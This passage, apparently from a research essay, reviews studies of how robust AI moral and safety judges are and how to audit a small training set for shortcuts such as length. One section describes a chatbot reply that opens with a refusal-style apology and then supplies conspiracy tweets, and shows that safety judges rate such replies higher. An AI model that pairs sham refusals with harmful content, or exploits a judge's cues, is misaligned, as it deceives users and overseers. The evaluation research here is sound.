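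They also found that many of the labels weren't moral judgements. For example, Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is a health warning. And they argued that averaging people's verdicts can't yield a system of ethics, because ethics develops through debate and dissent. That objection is serious for a system that gives verdicts to the public, but less so for the builder, who only wants to reproduce one careful reader's standard for good reasoning. The warning about mixed labels still applies to a set of forty sentences as much as to a set of a million.

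The early test closest to the builder's in sample size used GPT-3. In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) prompted the model with labelled examples from the part of the ETHICS dataset that labels one-sentence descriptions of actions as wrong or not wrong. The standard prompt had 32 examples. By choosing examples that shared words with the sentence being judged, and sampling several prompts when the model's answer was uncertain, they reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the people they recruited. GPT-3 also scored 80.3% when the examples had random labels, which suggests that pretraining contributed much more than the labelled examples.

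They then reworded sentences that GPT-3 had classified correctly, including many where it was most confident, and flipped its verdicts. Neither "I poured the hot coffee into the cup" nor "I dumped the burning hot coffee into the cup" describes doing something wrong, but GPT-3 misclassified the second. It also misclassified a sentence about a drunk driver who ignored friends' warnings, once the sentence added that the driver had gone home slowly and carefully. Rewording the 20 sentences that GPT-3 had most confidently misclassified also got it to answer correctly.

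Albrecht and colleagues asked people to confirm that each new version kept its label and roughly its meaning. That is a good check for a yes-or-no verdict, but some of the edits added facts. Driving slowly doesn't excuse driving drunk, but it makes the act slightly less reckless, so a judge that gives graded scores could reasonably raise the score a little. The team was also looking for rewordings that would make the judge fail, so the examples show that failures were easy to find but don't show how common they were.

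### The Moral Stories contrast sets

Fitzgerald's study is more systematic. It uses Moral Stories, a 2021 dataset by Emelin and others of short stories that crowdworkers wrote, each around a social norm. Each row gives the norm, a situation, an intention, a moral and an immoral action, and their consequences. Emelin and others trained a classifier on 20,000 rows to tell moral actions from immoral ones, and reported 99.8% accuracy when its input included the rest of the story. Fitzgerald's replica, a version of RoBERTa, reached 99.55% on 2,000 test items.

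Fitzgerald then edited the first 333 rows in four ways to make four contrast sets. One edit replaced the norm with an irrelevant or misleading one. Another slanted the wording toward the wrong verdict. A third changed a detail, often only three to five words, to reverse the correct verdict. The fourth, made by ChatGPT, swapped the characters' genders or names. The table splits the slanted texts into those that stated a verdict and those that only implied one.

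| Edit | Texts | Should the verdict change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – | 99.6% |
| Irrelevant or misleading norm | 333 | No | 98.2% |
| Different gender or name | 324 | No | 100% |
| Wrong verdict stated outright | 227 | No | 77.1% |
| Wrong verdict implied | 101 | No | 59.4% |
| Morally relevant detail changed | 188 | Yes | 51.6% |

Fitzgerald also reports an average accuracy of 83.7% across the sets. This average makes the classifier look better than it is, because more than half of the texts had only a new norm, gender or name. On the slanted and fact-changing texts together, accuracy was about 64%.

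The classifier's 51.6% accuracy on the edited stories means that its label correctly changed for roughly half of them, not that it performed at chance. It got nearly all the original stories right, so if its labels had stayed the same, it would have got nearly all the edited ones wrong. The label changed for 25 of 35 edits to the setting but only six of 23 edits to an object. In one of the object edits, a child hands out candy cigarettes instead of real ones. The two stories are almost identical in wording, and a reader has to know what a candy cigarette is to tell that the norm against pressuring people to smoke no longer applies.

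Fitzgerald suggests that the classifier responded more to settings than to objects because Moral Stories gives the situation its own column, while objects tend to appear within the description of an action. That's plausible, but the counts are small. The new labels also depend on Fitzgerald's own moral judgement, and people could disagree about the right verdict after an edit such as "gaining weight" to "losing weight".

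A training set of 20,000 rows is 500 times the size of the builder's, so a shortage of examples can't explain these failures.

#### When a rewording changes the facts

The slanted texts are harder to interpret. To decide whether a rewording kept the facts, Fitzgerald imagined one person in court speaking the original phrase and another speaking the revised one, and asked whether both could be describing the same action. This standard is loose, because two honest witnesses can describe the same action while one mentions a fact the other leaves out.

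Fitzgerald acknowledges that rewording can add information, and gives the example of someone throwing away "children's clothes" or "clothes that could have gone to impoverished children". Both phrases could describe the same clothes, but the second tells the reader that giving them away was a real option. A reader who judges the second version more harshly is responding to that information rather than to slant. Some of the 41 errors on the 101 texts with an implied verdict may therefore be reasonable responses to a changed story.

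The texts that state a verdict outright are better evidence. One of them reads "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". A competent reader would dismiss the added words because they give Sam no excuse. The classifier got 52 of 227 such texts wrong. Fitzgerald finds this mildly encouraging, since a classifier that responds to the word "morally" has at least connected its labels with the vocabulary of ethics. It is also a warning for anyone building a judge, because the judge could learn to reward sentences that contain words like "honest" or "fair" with no reasoning behind them.

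The misleading norms had little effect, but this doesn't show that the classifier detected that they were wrong, because a classifier that ignores norms would pass the test just as easily. Emelin and others found that adding norms to the input raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, so norms carry useful information. Fitzgerald guesses that they matter more during training than afterwards. A fact-changing test would help show whether the classifier uses the norm. It changes the norm so that the correct verdict changes, then checks whether the classifier's verdict changes too.

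### Apologies, padding and fake sources

Later tests mostly use larger models that judge by following a prompt. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked eleven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which of two chatbot replies was safer. The replies were to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. Safety is narrower than ethics, but it raises the same problem, because chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies and safety are confounded in the data.

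Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant separated the two by adding an apology to the start of a reply and leaving the rest unchanged. In one example, the reply begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supplies the conspiracy tweets the user asked for. Their other edits rephrased the reply at greater length, added fake sources, added a friendly offer of further help, or swapped the order of the two replies.

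Two tests measured the effect. In the tie test, the judge compares a reply with its edited copy and should call it a tie. The result is the percentage of comparisons the edited copy wins minus the percentage the original wins. In the win-rate test, the judge compares replies from two chatbots, and the result is the change in one chatbot's win rate, in percentage points, when its replies are edited the same way. The table shows six of the eleven judges.

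| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win rate | Longer wording, tie test | Longer wording, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

The apology changed GPT-4 Turbo's verdict in nearly every tie test but shifted win rates by only 15 points. This can happen because even a very slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison between otherwise identical replies, while a real difference in safety will often outweigh it. A tie test is therefore a good way to detect a preference, but a poor measure of how much harm it does. The tie test could still be more relevant for the builder, who may want to rank drafts of similar quality.

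Longer wording had almost no effect on win rates, although some reward models prefer longer text. A judge's agreement with human annotators didn't reliably predict its robustness. Larger models agreed more often than smaller ones, but they weren't consistently less sensitive to the edits. A panel of three judges, chosen partly so that their biases would cancel, did better than most single judges but was still sensitive to apologies.

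The apology doesn't change how harmful the tweets are, but the fake sources can make a reply more harmful. Most judges affected by the fake sources marked the reply down, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count as a bias without settling on a cause. But attributing a conspiracy theory to "Wikipedia and academic research" makes the misinformation more convincing, so it is reasonable for a safety judge to mark the reply down. The longer wording can also add harm, though less. In their example, "clear" evidence becomes "irrefutable" evidence, which is a stronger false claim. Changes like that could explain some of the preference for shorter replies in the tie test.

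### Changing only who the sentence is about

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) used 550 sentences from the justice part of ETHICS. These sentences look a lot like the builder's. Each pairs a claim that someone deserves something with a reason. A sentence counts as fair if the reason supports the claim, as in "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", and unfair if it doesn't, as in "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible".

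The researchers wrote each sentence in 27 versions, changing only the pronoun, the number of people, a name or a statement of gender. Nine language models then labelled all 14,850 versions as fair or unfair, with no training examples. Averaged over all versions, the best model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, was right 76% of the time, and the worst was barely better than guessing.

The changes had large effects on some models. Llama 3.2 3B called sentences fair 36 percentage points more often when they were about "he", "she" or "they" than when they were about "you". Every model called sentences fair more often when they were marked as being about women than about men, by 2 to 14 points. The models usually called sentences about non-binary people fair even more often. The gap between these and sentences about men was about 10 points for GPT-4o mini and about 30 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

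Accuracy can hide this bias because half of the sentences are fair and half are unfair. A judge that starts answering "fair" more often gets more of the fair sentences right and more of the unfair ones wrong. For Gemma 2 27B, changing the marker from women to men lowered the share of "fair" verdicts by 14 points but accuracy by only about 2.5 points. The builder's collection is also evenly split, so a similar bias could have little effect on the judge's accuracy there.

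Whether the moral content stayed the same depends on the edit. Changing "I" to "she" in "I deserve a big raise because I bring in lots of clients" keeps the claim and the reason. The first language model that Fernandes and colleagues used for the conversion made mistakes, so they checked and corrected the converted versions by hand.

The gender markers, which include phrases such as "as a man" placed after the first pronoun, are more doubtful. "I, as a man, deserve a raise" suggests that being a man is part of the reason, so a reader could fairly call the claim less just. The same phrase about a group that often faces discrimination may suggest a different background. The gender results therefore probably mix a bias about people with a response to what the marker implies. Comparing "he" with "she", with no marker, avoids this problem. Fitzgerald's classifier was given only plain swaps of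 this kind, of gender and name, and made no errors on them, but it was a different model on a different task.

### A judge whose improvement survived rewriting

The most encouraging result comes from a 2026 experiment on arguments rather than conduct. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) presents 951 critiques of written positions on subjects including normative ethics, decision theory and AI safety. An expert's ratings cover how central the attacked point is, how successful the attack is, whether its claims are correct, how clear it is, and how much of it is "dead weight" that doesn't bear on the position. Each critique also has an overall rating. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reuses the 763 critiques that people wrote and describes their ratings as coming from one reference rater, so a judge that does well on them has learned one person's standards, which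 is much like the builder's situation.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how its team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on these ratings with LoRA. The model reads a critique and gives a probability $p_k$ to each digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average

$$\text{rating} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k$$

The team trained the model to concentrate probability around the expert's rating, with partial credit for nearby digits. If they had trained only this average, the model could have produced a rating of 0.5 by splitting its probability evenly between 0 and 1.

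The team split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained model ranked the held-out critiques better than the original model every time. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. One of the five training sets had 343 critiques, more than eight times the builder's forty sentences. On that split, three passes through the data cut the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.076. Twelve passes cut it to 0.053, even though the team had set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation, which left only 262 critiques for training.

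The trained model improved mostly in how it scored bad critiques. In one test set, the original model had given a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the worthless critiques written by language models, compared with 10% of the equally worthless ones written by people. The trained model gave none of them such a high score. This raised the suspicion that it had simply learned to mark down the style of a language model.

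The improvement remained when the team tested the model on reworded critiques, so it did not come from memorising particular wording. On Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the original model in two of the five splits, although twelve passes of training on one split brought the Mandarin error down to 0.055, almost as low as the English error.

The original model's ratings were already nearly unaffected by paraphrasing, yet it overrated the worthless critiques, so stable ratings under rewording don't guarantee good ones. The improvement must come from something that survives a rewrite. This could be the quality of the argument, or it could be a habit of language models, such as the order in which they make points or a tendency to raise certain stock objections. The team acknowledges that superficial cues could survive paraphrasing. Testing pairs of critiques that differ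 in a single fact would help to separate these explanations. For example, someone could replace the one premise that makes a critique work with a false one, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the rating falls.

The result suggests that a few hundred careful ratings can improve a judge of reasoning without making it depend on the wording of its examples. It is weaker evidence about a linear probe trained on forty labels, because the Qwen model has 27 billion parameters and receives instructions that explain what to rate, while the builder's probe is given only the labels.

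### Agreeing with the verdict for a bad reason

Most tests of moral judgement measure whether a model reaches the same verdict as people. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that led to its verdict.

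In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) use arithmetic to illustrate the problem. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would be bad at mathematics, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

A judge trained on verdicts should approve both "I returned the wallet because its owner needed the money" and "I returned the wallet because a camera had filmed me", since returning the wallet was right in both cases. A judge of ethical reasoning should score the first much higher. Two people could also weigh keeping a promise against helping an injured cyclist with equal care and reach opposite decisions, and their reasoning could deserve the same score.

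A judge of reasoning needs contrast pairs that keep the act and change the reason. The Moral Stories edits can't replace these pairs because they change the correct verdict. The justice sentences from ETHICS are closer to what is needed, since their labels depend on the reason. The best model scored 76% on them, compared with near-perfect scores on Moral Stories, which suggests that judging reasons is harder.

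*MOREBENCH* (2025) scores the reasoning directly. Its team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A reply might gain points for noticing an affected person or lose points for recommending something illegal. A reply gets the top score if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, whatever it finally recommends.

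The team used something close to a contrast pair to test whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. For each of 30 dilemmas, experts wrote two good pieces of reasoning that argued for opposite conclusions. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, so there was no sign of a preference, though a test with so few cases could have missed a gap of a few points. The criteria did distinguish good reasoning from deliberately weak reasoning. This is the behaviour the builder of a judge wants, and it took at least 20 criteria per dilemma to get it.

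The models' scores for reasoning and for outcomes also differed. On average, the 14 reasoning models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. A test that checked only whether the final advice was acceptable would have missed most of that weakness.

Criteria don't remove the influence of wording altogether. Another language model decides whether a reply meets each one, and it sometimes disagrees with the experts. Longer replies also have more chances to meet criteria. *MOREBENCH* offers a corrected score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its replies in characters. This correction is so harsh that a model averaging 30 points with 500-character replies would end up with 60, ahead of a model averaging 55 points with 1,000-character replies. The corrected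 score could therefore favour the brief, thin reasoning that the builder is trying to avoid.

Kilov and colleagues asked six language models and a group of non-philosophers to explain what mattered morally in a dilemma and why. About 590 assessors then chose between pairs of answers. On 12 dilemmas from published work, every model did at least as well as the non-philosophers. Using a Bradley–Terry model, Kilov and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's answers would beat the non-philosophers' in about 58% of comparisons on identifying what mattered.

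The researchers then used 12 new dilemmas, with less loaded language and with the relevant facts placed among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the non-philosophers at identifying what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win only about 41% of comparisons. The published dilemmas had apparently made the task easier, either because their wording pointed to the relevant facts or because the models had seen them in training. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the two effects. This gives the builder a reason to write test sentences without words like "promise" or "unfair", which make the moral point obvious.

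Professional philosophers did no better than the non-philosophers on the new dilemmas. This result may reflect the assessors as much as the philosophers, since the assessors were members of the public who could have been responding to how an answer was written. Kilov and colleagues list style as a limitation and suggest having language models rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models' answers, which would be a rewording test on the assessors.

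## Audits of training data with the meaning left out

A rewording test needs a trained judge, but before training one, the builder can check whether features that ignore meaning predict the labels. The usual tool is a surface-only baseline, a small classifier that receives counts, such as the number of words and commas, but not the text. If it predicts held-out labels well, a judge trained on the same examples could also do well without learning the target property.

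### Building the baseline

The builder chooses the features before looking for patterns in the labels, because anyone who searches through enough features will find one that fits forty labels by chance. For the forty sentences, a reasonable list is word count, the average frequency of the words in ordinary English, the number of commas, the number of first-person pronouns, and a sentiment score from a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The sentiment score is a borderline surface feature, since people had to rate the words, but a program can compute it without interpreting the sentence.

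The builder next rescales the features to the same spread and fits a logistic regression. The feature list should be short because, by Cover's formula, a linear classifier with 27 features can fit more than 99% of the possible labellings of forty sentences, while one with five features can fit only about one in 820,000. The builder then measures held-out accuracy by cross-validation, keeping near-copies of a sentence in the same group.

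Chance accuracy can fall below 50% when the builder holds out one sentence at a time. Holding out an approved sentence leaves 19 approved and 20 rejected, so a classifier with useless features leans towards "rejected" and gets the held-out sentence wrong. The builder can estimate chance accuracy by shuffling the labels a few thousand times and repeating the whole procedure each time. The builder then compares the baseline with the full judge on the same held-out sentences. If the baseline gets 85% and the judge gets 87%, there is little evidence that the judge has learned anything beyond surface features.

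### Half of the question is enough

The method became well known in 2018 through work on SNLI. To make that dataset, crowdworkers read a sentence (the premise) and wrote three others (the hypotheses): one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be. The label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67.0% correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

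The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote contradictions by adding words like "nobody", true hypotheses by leaving out details, and uncertain ones by adding a purpose or a cause. As a result, true hypotheses were generally short and uncertain ones long. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of a true hypothesis described two dogs in a field as animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of that label.

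*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tried the same idea on ten datasets and did significantly better than always guessing the most common label on six. Having a language model write the examples doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

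Gururangan and colleagues also split the test examples into easy ones, which their baseline had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. Three leading models of the time, which saw both sentences, scored 92–93% on SNLI's easy examples and 69–73% on the hard ones. This suggests that the models relied on the same cues as the baseline, although the hard examples might also be harder for other reasons.

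### A register and a line break

A text's source can also reveal its label. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited ISOT, a popular fake-news dataset that combines articles from Reuters with articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Each article has a subject field. Real articles have one of two subjects and fake ones have one of six others, so a classifier that saw only this field made no mistakes.

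Verma then removed the field, the agency's name and duplicate articles, and trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs. Its F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles flagged. With just 543 training articles, the classifier already reached an F1 of 0.933. Deleting the thousand most informative words still left an F1 of 0.926, so no short list of giveaway words could explain the result. The two classes differed in their general style of writing. Real articles used "said" and the names of weekdays, while fake ones mentioned videos and image credits.

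With 135 training articles, F1 was only 0.680, compared with about 0.63 for answering "fake" every time. A builder who ran this word-based audit on so few articles could easily have missed how different the two classes were.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten datasets of scientific texts used to train and test detectors of machine-written text. They left out the words themselves and used 27 features, including sentence length, punctuation rates and the share of distinct words. A logistic regression on these features reached F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, of 0.833 to 0.997.

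On three sets of preprint abstracts, four formatting features were nearly enough to tell human abstracts from language models' abstracts: line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a random text from one class above a random text from the other, was 0.943 to 0.997. This happened because the people who assembled the data had kept the original line breaks in the human abstracts, while the models' abstracts were mostly unwrapped blocks. In one set, checking for a double space classified 99% of the abstracts correctly. Standardising the formatting cut the 27-feature score on these three sets to about 0.73–0.75 and hardly changed it on the other seven.

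### When a model collapses on a second dataset

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a fake-news classifier that may have relied on article length. In one collection of Urdu news, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa on this collection, and it classified 93% of held-out articles correctly. On a second Urdu collection, where half the articles were fake, it labeled 99.7% of all articles fake. Articles there averaged 160–170 words in both classes, so a rule that treats long articles as fake would produce this result. Training on the second collection and testing on the first gave 77% accuracy.

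Haroon reports a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.005 for the collapse. That can't be right, because a model that gives the same answer for every item in a balanced dataset scores about 0.33. The 0.005 is probably the F1 for real articles alone.

The length explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate length. A collapse in accuracy is good evidence that a model has learned something specific to its training data, but weak evidence of what that is. When Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and retrained the model, held-out accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%. However, many real articles were already shorter than 50 words, so much of the length difference remained, and Haroon did not test the retrained model on the second collection. A similar collapse occurred between two English collections, where the model's input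 was limited to the first 256 tokens of each article. The average article in both was more than twice that long, so the inputs differed little in length.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy's experiment gives better evidence of a cause. They trained RoBERTa on the preprint abstracts and tested it on four sets without the formatting difference. The model gave the same answer to everything and averaged 0.333. After they standardised the formatting and retrained the model, the average rose to 0.652. They had changed only the formatting, so it accounts for the improvement.

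Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem in Verma's experiments either. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from its training subjects and 0.26 on articles from other subjects. Part of the drop occurred because the new subjects had a smaller share of fake articles, but the score was still only 0.69 when Verma matched the shares.

### Pruning until the baseline fails

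Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and then tried to repair it. They used a version with 790 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They measured six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether it opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words such as "probably", the word count, the average word length and the share of distinct words. A logistic regression on these features, with no access to the questions, classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715.

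The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a baseline's success does not show which feature is responsible. Namjoo and colleagues investigated this by removing features. Removing the opening-negation feature had almost no effect, because the negation count carried much of the same information. Removing both lowered the AUC to 0.592. The word "nothing" appeared in 61 right answers and no wrong ones.

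Their repair removes the pairs that most strongly reinforce the pattern. Each pair $i$ gets the score

$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}[\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar\Delta_f > 0]$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the baseline's weight on feature $f$, $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the right answer's value minus the wrong answer's, in standard deviations, and $\bar\Delta_f$ is the average difference between right and wrong answers. The last factor is 1 if the pair differs in the usual direction and 0 otherwise. The method removes the pair with the highest score, refits the baseline and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pairs that don't push the AUC above that limit.

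Pruning with the new method left 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. Removing the same number of pairs at random left the AUC at 0.715. AFLite, an older method that removes examples whose labels are easy to predict from embeddings, left it at 0.603. This comparison favours the new method, because the same six features are used to prune the pairs and to evaluate the result.

Namjoo and colleagues also checked how pruning affected linear probes on fixed embeddings, the kind of judge the builder has. They trained probes on nine models' embeddings and tested them on 131 new pairs with the usual pattern reversed, so that the false answer had the negation, the hedging and the extra words. The probe on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 27% of the time after training on the full dataset and 45% after training on the pruned one. Training it on random subsets of 476 pairs did not help. Pruning significantly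 improved five of the nine probes and made none significantly worse. On 131 pairs written without any such pattern, it made no significant difference.

The probe that scored 27% did far worse than guessing, so it was responding to something that favoured the false answers. The pruned version still scored below half, which suggests that pruning did not remove every misleading cue. The reversed pairs also read oddly. One false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", which few people would write unprompted. These pairs show how probes behave in an extreme case, and the probes learned from 1,580 labelled answers rather than forty.

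### Auditing the forty sentences

The simplest audit of the builder's data needs only a word count.

| Length | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 words | 18 | 3 |
| 12 words or more | 2 | 17 |

The rule "fewer than 12 words means approved" gets 35 of the 40 labels right, far too many to be chance, so a judge trained on them could clearly learn length as a shortcut.

The length rule's success on 35 sentences doesn't establish that the judge uses length. A judge that responded only to soundness and got every sentence right would agree with the rule on those 35. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) puts it, a successful baseline of this kind "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it".

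Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that DeBERTa could not use the available shortcut because its tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces. It scored 0.69–0.77 on the three sets of preprint abstracts, while RoBERTa, whose tokenizer preserves this whitespace, scored above 0.99. The builder's embedding model might similarly retain little information about length, but the builder would need to test the trained judge to find out.

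Comparing the judge with the length-rule baseline is also inconclusive. Even a judge that labelled all forty sentences correctly in cross-validation would beat the rule only on the five sentences the rule gets wrong, which are too few to establish that the judge is better than counting words.

Pruning is a poor way to fix such a small collection. If the builder removed every sentence that the rule gets right, five would remain, with all the long ones approved and all the short ones rejected. Length would then predict the labels perfectly, but in the opposite direction. Gururangan and colleagues warn of the same effect in SNLI, where removing the contradictions that contain "no" would make "no" a sign of the other labels. They suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

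The builder therefore needs to write new sentences. Adding 15 short unsound ones and 15 long sound ones would bring the total to 70, and the 12-word rule would get half of them right. The builder should then rerun the audit with all five features. If the new short sentences are all blunt confessions like "I stole it because I could", length will no longer predict the labels, but tone may predict them even better.

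### When the baseline finds nothing

If the baseline had labelled 20 of the 40 sentences correctly, that should not have reassured the builder, because the score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 34% to 66%. To beat chance at the 5% level, a baseline needs at least 26 correct answers, and one with a true accuracy of 60% would fall short about two times in three. Larger samples can also leave a lot of doubt. Namjoo and colleagues got an AUC of exactly 0.500 on 277 examples from RTE, but the confidence interval ran from 0.435 to 0.571.

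A baseline also can't detect a feature that nobody included in it. In one set of preprint abstracts, document length had an AUC of 0.503, while the four formatting features reached 0.997. An audit of length alone would have passed this dataset, even though a search for double spaces could separate its two classes.

Some cues appear only in combination. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the two together reveal the label. In the most extreme version, a classifier can label every example correctly when it sees both sentences but can't beat chance when it sees only one.

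Something similar could happen with the builder's features. Suppose the approved sentences were either short and in the first person or long and in the third person, the rejected ones had the other two combinations, and all four combinations were equally common. Neither length nor person alone would predict the label, and a logistic regression on both would also fail, because no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Adding the product of the two features would reveal the pattern, but five features have ten such products, and each added product makes it easier for the baseline to fit forty labels by coincidence.

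### Features that are partly legitimate

Some features predict the label for a good reason. TruthfulQA's questions invite false beliefs, so a correct answer often has to deny something, and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation can be appropriate there. In SNLI, the word "animal" predicts a true hypothesis partly because a dog is an animal. Removing every example with such a cue would also remove some of what the model should learn.

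Length could be a partly legitimate feature for a judge of ethical reasoning, since stating a reason takes words. The word "because" is even more closely connected to reasons. This argument can't justify the builder's 12-word rule, though, because that rule favours short sentences.

The decision would be harder if the approved sentences were mostly long. The builder could still balance the collection by length without removing reasons, since a reason can be short ("I lied to save him") and long rationalisations are easy to write. Training on balanced data would stop rewarding the judge for using length, so the judge might lose some accuracy on ordinary writing, where length could be a useful hint.

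Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what the judge is for. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat differences in average word length between human and machine writing as a legitimate signal, but note that such stylistic signals can reverse in other settings. A real correlation with length may help a judge that only sorts sentences much like those in the collection. But if the judge will be used to choose among drafts, a writer could raise the score by adding words, so it should be trained on examples in which extra words don't improve the rating.

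## Testing whether a trained judge rewards ethical content or simple wording

An audit of the labels can reveal that a judge could have learned a shortcut, but the builder has to experiment on the trained judge to find out whether it did. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates such experiments for text classifiers. The method proposes possible shortcuts, checks which ones predict the labels, and edits each one out of real texts to see whether the model's answers change.

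### Patterns in the labels and patterns in the model

Most of their work used MultiNLI, whose sentence pairs have the same three labels as SNLI. They drew 5,000 training examples and gave them in batches to the language model GPT-4o, without the labels so it could not tailor its suggestions to them. GPT-4o proposed surface patterns and wrote a short computer test for each, such as whether the second sentence contains "never", "no" or "not". It produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the pipeline merged duplicates and repaired or dropped faulty tests.

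In the next stage, Ravuru and Srivastava looked for patterns that predict a label. They split the examples 70:30 and required each pattern to be significantly associated with a label in the larger part and again in the smaller one. They measured the association with an odds ratio, the odds of the label among examples with the pattern divided by the odds among examples without it. After further filtering, they kept the ten patterns that scored best on a mix of strength, frequency and precision.

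Only then did they test whether a trained model used the patterns. GPT-4o edited texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, the computer test confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. For $n$ original texts $x_j$ and their edited versions $x_j'$, the effect of removing a pattern that predicts label $y$ is

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\big[p(y \mid x_j') - p(y \mid x_j)\big]$$

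A pattern counted as used if the model's probability for $y$ fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in all three training runs of each model. The largest effect came from removing most of the overlap in words between the two sentences, which lowered the probability that one followed from the other by 15 points. When the second sentence was more than one and a half times as long as the first, shortening it lowered the probability of the "neither" label by 11 points. Removing three patterns that BERT relied on, all combinations involving words like "never" or "all", hardly affected RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same data, so an audit of the labels could not have revealed this difference.

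The tenth pattern had the strongest association with a label, with an odds ratio of 10, but neither model met the standard for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong association in the data does not guarantee use, but the result is better described as inconclusive. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9 points for negation words, which counted as used. They had only 27 pairs of texts for this pattern, and would have needed about 80 to detect an effect of that size relative to its spread four times out of five.

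Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on BERT models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Words like "terrible" and "excellent" strongly predicted the labels, but none of the 13 patterns with enough texts to test counted as used by the models, and the average effects were below one percentage point. The researchers had expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the labels record.

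I think this result is weaker evidence about tone than it seems. An edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so the text still contains other negative wording. The experiment therefore shows that the model did not depend on a particular short list of words, but a model that relied on overall tone could easily pass. Similarly, if the builder deleted "nice" from a sentence and the score stayed the same, the judge could still be scoring tone.

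A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But removing a pattern also changes other things in the text, and when several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on what each pattern contributes. The method also only covers shortcuts that someone can write as a simple computer test, which excludes most of what people mean by tone or style.

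### What still works with forty sentences

The statistical stage works with 5,000 examples, but 40 are too few. Setting aside 30% for replication would give 12 sentences, say six approved and six rejected. If five of the approved sentences and one of the rejected were short, roughly as expected from the builder's collection, the usual significance test would give a p-value of 0.08. Even a shortcut that sorts 35 of the 40 sentences correctly would often fail to replicate. The builder has to find suspected shortcuts another way, either by thinking about how the sentences came to be written or by using a surface-only baseline.

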